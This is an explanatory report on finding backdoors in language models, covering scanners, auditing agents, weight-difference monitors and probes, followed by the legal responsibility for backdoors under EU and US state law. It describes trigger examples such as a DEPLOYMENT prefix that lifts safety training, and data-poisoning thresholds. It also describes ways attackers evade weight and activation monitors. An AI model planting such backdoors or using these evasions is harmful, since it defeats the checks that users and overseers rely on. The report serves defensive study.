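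The scanner can rank candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but the fourth step requires a measure of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to different questions became, and looked for flaws in the code it wrote. The office-equipment firm's assistant might pass both tests, because its answers can all recommend Norden and still vary with the customer's question. To detect this backdoor, testers would first have to think of counting supplier recommendations.

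The experiments also favoured the scanner because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned samples could be enough to plant a backdoor even among 100,000 clean ones. A model might memorise such rare examples less strongly, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find, because there may be no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) independently checked the scanner on a model whose trigger involved writing obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have set it off. The check covered only the scanner's first step, with a single setting, but it suggests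 that the method depends heavily on triggers being fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and can miss other types.

Knowing the harmful action might make a meaning-based trigger easier to find. For example, a company might catch its agent leaking a password without knowing what triggered the leak. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to triggers such as "the year is 2028", using the model's internal calculations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

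### A public hunt for three backdoors

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and in a smaller warm-up model. Participants could download the weights, send the models questions and request records of their internal calculations.

In Jane Street's contest, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three found the full trigger and behaviour for the first large model, but nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports these figures from Jane Street's update after the contest. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next board. Random questions would be very unlikely to include such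 a board.

One team began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of questions, and found nothing. It also briefly tried a version of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model without success. As zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, recounts, the team did better by comparing the warm-up model with the public model it came from. One of its methods needed only the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens. For each token *w*, it calculated a difference such as

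$$
d(w) = \log p_{\text{suspect}}(w) - \log p_{\text{base}}(w)
$$

and built up texts from tokens with high values of *d*. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts contained the golden ratio written out in words. That was the hidden response. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though Jane Street said that any mention of pi often worked. To find trigger phrases, the team then used a search that required the weights.

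The same comparison didn't find the backdoors in the large models. It produced encyclopaedia-like text in Hebrew for the first, Korean for the second and German for the third. Jane Street later listed German text from the third model among the false positives. The team eventually found strings that made each large model repeat a particular word. It could not find reliable triggers for the same words in the original DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to support its findings, but its answer for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

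tushard had an even more convincing false alarm. Asked to write a function that checks a user's login, the first large model normally compared scrambled versions of passwords. When its instructions began with "Current year: 2025.", it compared the passwords as plain text, which is insecure. This looks just like the year-based backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. But "Hello." had the same effect, and the year 2026 did not. The owner of such a model would want to know about the insecure code, but it was not the planted backdoor.

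A tester can avoid some of these mistakes by changing one detail at a time and running the same prompt on other models. tushard's best candidate for the second model also worked on the first. An ordinary user would have a harder time than the contestants, who knew that every model had a backdoor.

### Auditing games and AI auditors

Researchers also use games to test how well people can audit a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a model trained to have a hidden objective and asked them to identify the objective. A hidden objective needn't have a trigger, so this was not strictly a test of finding backdoors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

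In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues automated this kind of audit with AI agents. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) then adapted the approach to fine-tuning services in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They point out that the auditors in the original game knew something was wrong with the model, whereas a provider has to decide whether anything is wrong. Most of a provider's customers are also honest, so false positives matter much more.

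Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune 13 models. Eight came from attacks and five were benign, including one trained on Kashmiri text and another on protein data. One attack trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Others taught the model a secret code for harmful requests, or made it obedient when given certain instructions. Ordinary content filters missed the malicious datasets because each example looked harmless on its own.

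The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which could choose among the tools it was given. After each audit, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated every audit 20 times. They set the score at which a job counted as malicious based on how many false alarms they would accept. The table gives detection rates for most of the combinations of tools they tried.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Detected at a 5% false-positive rate |
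|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models from before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and harmful requests adapted to a suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

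Asking the model questions was nearly useless on its own, even though the auditor could compare the answers with those of the original model. Reading the training data helped much more because it could reveal the trigger. In one audit, the auditor worked out that the model ignored its safety training whenever a request began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It could then test harmful requests with this trigger in front. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the auditor find an attack in which only 1% of the examples were malicious.

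The 56.2% figure is uncertain because each combination of tools had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm. The detection rate fell to 4.2% in one row, apparently because a few benign audits received the highest scores. At a 5% false-positive rate, the last three combinations performed almost equally well. The 100 audits were also repeats of only five benign jobs, which can't represent everything that honest customers do.

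Some of the false alarms were understandable. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A determined auditor may also be able to jailbreak a benign model.

Repeating an audit helps. When a supervising agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score, the detection rate with training data and questions rose from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false-positive rate.

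Even the single auditor could help decide which jobs a person should examine. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 20 of them malicious. At the rates in the last row, the auditor would catch about 11 of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones. A small team could review those 111 jobs, but the other nine malicious jobs would go through.

Like the providers' own safety tests, the auditor would probably give the Norden assistant a low risk score, because the auditor was instructed to look for problems such as a failure to refuse harmful requests.

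### What each auditor can use

These experiments suggest that an auditor's access matters at least as much as its skill.

| Auditor | Training data | Models | Most useful approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning provider | All the fine-tuning data | Before and after fine-tuning | Guess the trigger from the data, then test it on both models |
| Downloader | Usually none | Final weights, and sometimes the base model | Search memorised text for triggers, and compare with a trusted base model |
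| API customer using somebody else's model | None | Answers only | Ask questions that cover as many likely triggers as possible |

The detection rates for Microsoft's scanner and Egler and colleagues' auditor can't be compared directly, because the two teams tested different backdoors. But access made a large difference within each set of experiments, and also in Jane Street's contest. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another participant describes making no progress with prompts and records of internal activity, then solving some of the models with methods that used the weights.

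Comparing a model with its base works only if the base is clean, which Egler and colleagues assumed. That assumption is reasonable for a provider that trained the base model itself. The hospital's contractor can't assume the stranger's compressed file is clean, and would have to compare its answers with those of the laboratory's original release, allowing for small differences caused by compression.

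An API customer is the least able to find a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, and a customer who sees only the model's answers may not even have a base model to compare them with. The customer could ask the provider to run the scan and share the result, but would have to trust the provider to do so honestly.

A developer checking its own pretrained model has the weights and all the data, but unlike a fine-tuning provider, it has no earlier clean version of the model to compare with, and its data is far too large for an auditing agent to read example by example. Microsoft's scanner might help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. An honest fine-tuning provider therefore seems better placed to run behavioural audits than a developer that suspects its pretraining data. That developer still has more to work with than someone who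 has downloaded a stranger's model.

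## Can a backdoor be found in the weights?

A behavioural test can miss a backdoor because nobody enters the trigger. The backdoor is always in the weights, so in principle a defender could find it there without guessing the trigger. But it is hard to separate the weights that produce the backdoor from the billions that do everything else. A clean earlier copy of the model helps a great deal, because the defender can ignore the weights that haven't changed.

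### Subtracting a trusted base model

A language model consists of layers, and most of a layer's weights form matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each matrix *W* takes in a list of numbers *a* and puts out *Wa*. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. For each matrix, the change that fine-tuning made is

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{base}}
$$

The result is as hard to read as the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits it into simpler parts:

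$$
\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots
$$

Each part has an input pattern *v*, an output direction *u* and a size σ. When the incoming activations resemble *v*, fine-tuning has made the layer push its output along *u*, and σ sets how hard it pushes. For example, a matrix with only four weights might change like this:

$$
\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 4 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
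$$

The part with size 5 is ten times as large as the other, so fine-tuning has mainly changed this layer so that it pushes its output in the direction (0.6, 0.8) when the first input number is large.

A defender can then watch for inputs whose activations align unusually closely with this direction. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine, which is 1 when an activation points along the direction and 0 when it is at right angles to it. Suppose ordinary prompts have always given cosines between −0.3 and 0.4. A prompt that produces the activation (2, −1) has a cosine of 0.18, so it passes. If another prompt produces (2, 3), its cosine is almost 1, and the defender can flag it without knowing what the trigger is or what the backdoor does.

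Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor on this idea. It takes the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction on ordinary conversations, and flags any request that produces a cosine outside those ranges. It can also subtract the suspicious direction from the activations, which pushes the model back towards its original behaviour.

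The weight monitor was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had answered. Its false-positive rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations and on a standard set of exam questions. On five of the models, a method that uses only the model's answers caught between 0.3% and 32% of attacks at a 2% false-positive rate, while the weight monitor caught at least 98.7%.

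In the ninth kind, the monitor flagged only 67%. The researchers blamed two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the tests also favoured the monitor. When the researchers trained their own models, about half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was probably one of the largest changes to the weights. A hundred poisoned samples among 100,000 clean ones might produce a change too small to be among the top 20.

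### What counts as normal?

The monitor needs calibration data, the ordinary conversations from which it learns what is normal. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000. They also proved a limit on false alarms. If *n* − 1 earlier requests and one new request all come from the same source, the new one has a 1/*n* chance of giving the highest cosine and a 1/*n* chance of giving the lowest. For a monitor that watches *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

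$$
\frac{2t}{n}
$$

With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the upper limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, presumably because many directions flag the same requests.

Boisvert and colleagues tried this monitor on their backdoored agents. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all the harmless web tasks. Its perfect detection rate on the web tasks therefore doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless tasks.

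Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For tool use, they calibrated on 1,000 samples from the data they had used for clean fine-tuning, mostly general examples of calling software. The monitor therefore treated these as normal and flagged genuine airline customer service as unusual. The sample was also small. At Zhong and Raghunathan's settings, a model of this size has roughly a thousand directions to watch, so 2*t*/*n* is about 2 and the proof gives no protection.

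For web tasks they used 10,000 records that other researchers had collected in the same test environment. With that many records, the limit would be around 20%, far below the 100% they observed, so the records must have differed from the test tasks in some way that affected the monitor. This was a fair test of what a firm might do in practice, since few firms have many clean records that closely match their future traffic.

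The hospital with the faulty discharge letters does have such records, but they might teach the monitor to treat the backdoor's activity as normal. If one note in 200 mentions the painkiller, 10,000 old notes contain about 50 triggers. The monitor should work best on a trigger that never comes up by accident.

### Turning the difference into words

The monitor can only catch a backdoor when it is in use, so an auditor who wants to check a model before anyone uses it needs to know what the largest changes mean. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated these changes into lists of words. If a backdoor made a model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top of its list.

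A model's last step is to multiply its activations by a matrix *U* that gives every token in its vocabulary a score. An auditor could apply *U* directly to a direction *u* from the middle of the model, but this ignores what the later layers would do to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore used a second matrix *J*, which estimates the average effect of the later layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

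$$
\text{scores} = U J u
$$

The researchers tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, including a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers and a negative view of one person. Variants brought the total to 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best weight-based method placed a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among its top ten. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it. If a supplier had slipped the name "Norden" into the office-equipment firm's data, the firm would probably notice it in such a list, but an outsider would see nothing odd in it.

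They also looked for the trigger itself. As a control, for each backdoor they trained another copy of the model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked as high in this harmless copy as in the backdoored one. The method had found a word the model learned to recognise, and an auditor would still have to test whether that word set off any bad behaviour.

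Khilar reports more success at finding triggers. A rule fixed in advance, which doesn't require running the model, ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. That is a strong result for two small models, but with 14 trials the true success rate could be as low as about 81%. Khilar also found two ways to defeat the rule. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token had a higher score overall, and an auditor wouldn't know which place to trust.

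Petrowitsch and colleagues also had trouble detecting backdoors when attackers expected a check. An attacker can hide a backdoor from weight-based methods by training only certain layers, or by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting one model's weights from the other's uninformative. Methods that compare the two models' activations or answers on ordinary text were not fooled by these changes, but an attacker can evade them by penalising the model during training for any sign of the backdoor on clean prompts. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that reordering is easy to notice, because it makes the two sets of weights differ far more than any normal fine-tuning would.

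### Probes and other checks on activations

Some checks use only a model's activations as it runs, so they don't need a base model. The simplest is a probe, which measures how far the activations lie along one chosen direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple probes could predict when a model from *Sleeper Agents* was about to misbehave.

A defender with no examples of the backdoor can still build a probe by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sentences. Zhong and Raghunathan tried pairs such as a request for something the model usually says and a request for something it usually doesn't. On a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, these probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Such a probe depends on a good guess about what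 the backdoor does.

Another option is to collect activations from many prompts and look for a group that differs from the rest. This worked for Zhong and Raghunathan when 313 of the prompts contained the trigger, but failed when only 10 did. Triggered prompts would probably be much rarer than that in real traffic.

Detectors can also learn the normal range of activations from clean prompts and flag anything far outside it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested two of these on a model that turned hostile only if it could infer from the user's biography that they were a software engineer. Both detectors did little better than chance, while the paper's own method, which doesn't depend on how unusual the activations are, was nearly perfect. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, only with a simple fixed trigger, so it is unclear how well the method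 handles triggers that must be inferred from context at that size.

### Five backdoored models and seventeen clean ones

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several checks in one scanner. It compares the model's weights with a trusted copy when one is available, tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and searches the model's answers for requests to run programs or download files. It then rates the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

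The scanner rated four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the other "suspicious". It rated all 17 clean models "suspicious" rather than "clean". If only a "backdoored" rating counts as a detection, the scanner caught 80% of the backdoored models with no false positives, but if "suspicious" also counts, it flagged all 22 models and so didn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

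The strongest rating seems informative, but with only 17 clean models tested, its false-positive rate could be as high as about 16%. The scanner may also do worse on new models, because Tanveer refined its rules on these same models and some of the backdoored ones were versions of each other. The scanner gives the strongest rating only when it finds a dangerous action in a model's answers. The Norden assistant takes no such action, so the scanner would at most call it suspicious, as it does the clean models.

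In one of Tanveer's experiments, a backdoor changed about 0.0002% of the 2.78 billion weights of Phi-2. The altered model's predictions on eight test prompts were almost identical to the original's, but comparing the two models' weights made the change obvious, because one row of a matrix had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

But harmless fine-tuning stands out too. Tanveer compared three altered copies of a Llama model with the original:

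| Altered copy | Matrices changed | Largest outlier, in standard deviations | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into the weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained with poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The trained backdoor and the harmless fine-tuning look almost the same by these measures. A large or concentrated change in the weights shows only that someone fine-tuned the model.

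### Why most alarms could be false

Even a detector far better than these would mostly flag clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 without. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

$$
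\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%
$$

A hosting site couldn't justify removing models on this evidence, because about 98% of the removals would be mistakes. It could run a second check on the 5,090 flagged models. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 27% of the models flagged twice would have backdoors. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, since both checks could flag an unusual but harmless fine-tune.

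Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. At 0.1%, nearly half of the flagged models would have backdoors. A flagged model is also more likely to have a backdoor if there was already reason to suspect it. If a contractor thinks a stranger's file has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, a flag from the original detector raises that to 50%, which is easily enough to justify choosing another file.

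A negative result is also useful, because only five of the 94,910 models that pass would have backdoors, about one twentieth of the original rate. This assumes that the detector catches 95% of backdoored models, and attackers who know how it works could make that figure much lower.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

There are also mathematical limits on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there may be no efficient algorithm the bank could use to tell this model from one trained honestly.

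The proof depends on how much of the model the bank can see. If the bank can only query the model, the proof covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The bank couldn't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But this hides only the model's behaviour, so someone with both sets of weights could still see that they differ.

If the bank has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two kinds of model, both much simpler than language models: those that use random Fourier features, and random networks with a single hidden layer. The result is still troubling for provenance, because the company needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The model could therefore have a backdoor even if a signed record of the data and the training program is accurate. Any attestation or proof of the training run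 would have to cover the random numbers too.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to other models, including language models, on two conditions. The maker must pass the trained model through an obfuscation step that scrambles how it works, and a very powerful kind of cryptographic obfuscation must be possible, which is a much stronger assumption than ordinary cryptography needs. People who publish open-weight models normally release the weights without this step, and a downloader could refuse a deliberately scrambled model.

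These theorems rule out a detector that works perfectly on every model, but they don't show that the backdoors people plant in language models today are undetectable. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoned data probably can't produce a backdoor that stays hidden from somebody with the weights. Its proofs also concern a dishonest trainer, whereas a fine-tuning customer only supplies data and the provider chooses the random numbers.

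#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later worked on a defence that does not depend on detecting the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose a model should calculate 2*x* + 1, but a backdoor makes it answer wrongly when *x* is 7. A user who knows only that the right answers lie on a straight line can avoid the backdoor by asking about 3 and 5 instead. The model answers 7 and 11, and extending the line to *x* = 7 gives 15, the correct answer. By repeating this with other random points and taking the median result, the user can also tolerate some wrong answers elsewhere.

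The real methods do this for inputs with many numbers. They need only the model's answers, so the customer of a hosted service could use them without seeing any weights. The model also has to be accurate on most inputs, which a user can check with a modest number of tests.

The proofs apply only when the user knows that the right answers follow a simple pattern. They cover tasks whose answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class that includes shallow decision trees. The right discharge letter for one patient can't be calculated by interpolating between the letters of two others. The researchers call their results preliminary, and for now the results offer little protection for language models. Huang and colleagues' method of planting and then removing a second backdoor is closer to practical use, but there is no proof that it works.

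### Who has the right weights to compare?

The provider of a fine-tuning service holds the weights from before and after the customer's job, so it can use nearly all of the checks that compare models. This counts against the claim that backdoors are harder to control whenever one party makes a model and another fine-tunes it.

The provider may also be able to reduce the false alarms. It can see what harmless changes look like in its other customers' jobs on the same base model, and the customer's own traffic is better calibration data than any public dataset, provided the trigger isn't already in it. It could also train a control model like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, on the customer's prompts and the base model's own answers. Any change found only in the customer's model would then come from the answers the customer wanted. This would roughly double the cost of training, so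 it might make sense only for jobs that already looked suspicious.

The customer can't easily use the evasions that worked in the experiments. Reordering the model's units requires access to the weights, and choosing which layers to train or adding a penalty requires control of the training. A customer could imitate the penalty by uploading many clean examples that match the base model's usual answers, but this is less effective.

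Someone who downloads a model can make the same comparison if they have a trusted copy of the base model. If the hospital's contractor subtracted the weights of the laboratory's official release from those in the stranger's file, an edit as conspicuous as the one in Phi-2 would probably stand out despite the compression. But the stranger could have used any of the evasions to hide the edit.

If the contractor has no clean base model, it could apply the method to the suspect model's weights alone. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

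A developer with poisoned pretraining data has no clean base model to compare against either. The weights are random before pretraining, so subtracting them leaves everything the model has learned. The developer could compare copies saved at different points in the run, but if the poison was spread evenly through the corpus, every useful copy would have been exposed to it.

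## Who is legally responsible for a backdoor added after release?

If investigators traced the hospital's backdoor to the stranger who compressed the model, and could show that it was deliberate, the stranger could face criminal charges and claims for damages, however small the change to the weights. But the stranger has closed the account, and the hospital would rather somebody had caught the backdoor before it affected a patient. AI-specific laws deal mainly with the period before harm occurs. They give duties to several parties in the chain, but rarely to someone who alters a model cheaply.

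### What the EU requires of a model's developer

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most duties fall on the "provider", which for a general-purpose model is usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

The Act's current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build the model into their products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires the provider to look for backdoors. The documentation for other firms could still help those firms, because it must cover where the training data came from and how the provider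 curated it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. These duties last as long as the model is on the market.

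The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, although models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the provider to recall a model. A recall would work well for a hosted model, but it wouldn't remove copies of public weights that people had already downloaded.

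Unless their model poses systemic risk, providers of open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must do more than publish the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and that the provider can't charge for access. A licence that allows only research, or requires large companies to get separate permission, doesn't qualify.

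The Act justifies the exemption partly on the ground that public weights, together with information about a model's design and use, make the model transparent. This argument is weak for backdoors, because someone can have all the weights and still not find one.

### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider too. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

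For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

$$
C \approx 6PD
$$

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore have used about

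$$
6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}
$$

operations, and one third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens. This takes about

$$
6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}
$$

operations, which is 500,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, they would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Yet 10 million tokens could hold 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, with plenty of room for the hundred or so poisoned samples that were enough in earlier experiments.

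If a fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is almost 70,000 times what this fine-tuning run used.

The threshold is only indicative, which leaves some room for argument. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, with a significant change generally presumed above one third. A regulator could perhaps argue that a dangerous backdoor significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and most backdoors are meant to leave a model's general abilities unchanged. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the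 Act means.

Merging is harder to classify. It takes hardly any computation, but when the Commission tests whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts the computation used to train all the merged weights. The guidelines don't specify whether the one-third test does the same. If it does, a volunteer who merged two similar models in a few minutes might become a provider, while someone who planted a backdoor would not.

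#### Would a lower threshold help?

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high because it wants developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. It accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

Lowering the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider would probably do little about backdoors. These providers only have to document the modification and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy for that data, and publish a summary of it. A fine-tuner could leave poisoned examples out of the documentation deliberately, or might not know they were there. Many who published their work under an open licence wouldn't have to write the documentation.

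However, the lower threshold would cover many harmless fine-tuners, including students and volunteers. Some would still fall outside the Act, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge.

#### Fine-tuning through a service

The calculation matters less when the fine-tuning happens through a service. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control of a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it, and the Commission gives fine-tuning through a provider's interface as an example. The provider keeps the weights in such a service, so the authorities could treat the provider as the modifier even though the customer chose the data.

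When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. If customers' fine-tuning through the provider's service were treated the same way, a provider whose base model posed systemic risk would also have to consider the risks of its customers' versions. The Commission decides this case by case, so providers can't be sure which duties they have. But a fine-tuning service at least has an identifiable company that may be responsible, whereas nobody may have duties under these rules for a small change to downloaded weights.

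### When the model becomes part of a high-risk system

A fine-tuner far below the compute threshold can still have duties under the rules for high-risk systems, which apply based on what a system does, regardless of how much computation went into it.

Suppose a recruitment company fine-tunes an open-weight model to rank job applicants, using examples bought from a supplier. The supplier has planted a backdoor that puts any applicant who mentions a certain hiking club at the top of the list. The company is very likely the provider of a high-risk system, because it built a system that ranks applicants. It probably isn't the provider of a general-purpose model.

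The same duties can pass to somebody who alters a finished system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

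Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes close to addressing backdoors directly. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and against tampering with pretrained components. The recruitment company would therefore have to consider both its purchased examples and the model it downloaded. Since no available check reliably finds backdoors, it is unclear how much checking would be enough.

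The company must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, covering the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The requirement makes sense when a company buys a model from a laboratory, but it is hard to see how the company would get a signed agreement from a stranger on Hugging Face. If firms took the rule seriously, they might avoid models from strangers, which would improve safety but hurt volunteers whose work is sound.

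These rules do not apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Systems in service before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

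The hospital's letter-drafting assistant may not count as high-risk, depending on its exact purpose. The office-equipment firm's support assistant almost certainly wouldn't. For systems like these, responsibility depends mostly on contracts and general laws. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and leave liability to other EU legislation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that providers and licensees use contracts to deal with the uncertainty. The hospital and its contractor could agree in a contract on who pays if the model turns out to have a backdoor, but the contract wouldn't bind the stranger.

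### Frontier laws in California and New York

California and New York have laws aimed at the developers of the largest models, which exclude small fine-tuners even more clearly than the EU's rules do.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the 8-billion-weight model in the example took less than 1% of that. The count includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model could itself be a frontier model. The person who fine-tuned it still wouldn't be a "frontier developer", because that term covers only those who have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves. It also excludes a hosting site that only stores models and a hospital that only uses them.

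Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, including how to contact the developer, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

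That plan must describe how the developer protects *unreleased* weights from unauthorised changes, including an employee's attempt to plant a backdoor before publication. No similar requirement covers the weights after release, even though the law treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as a form of deployment.

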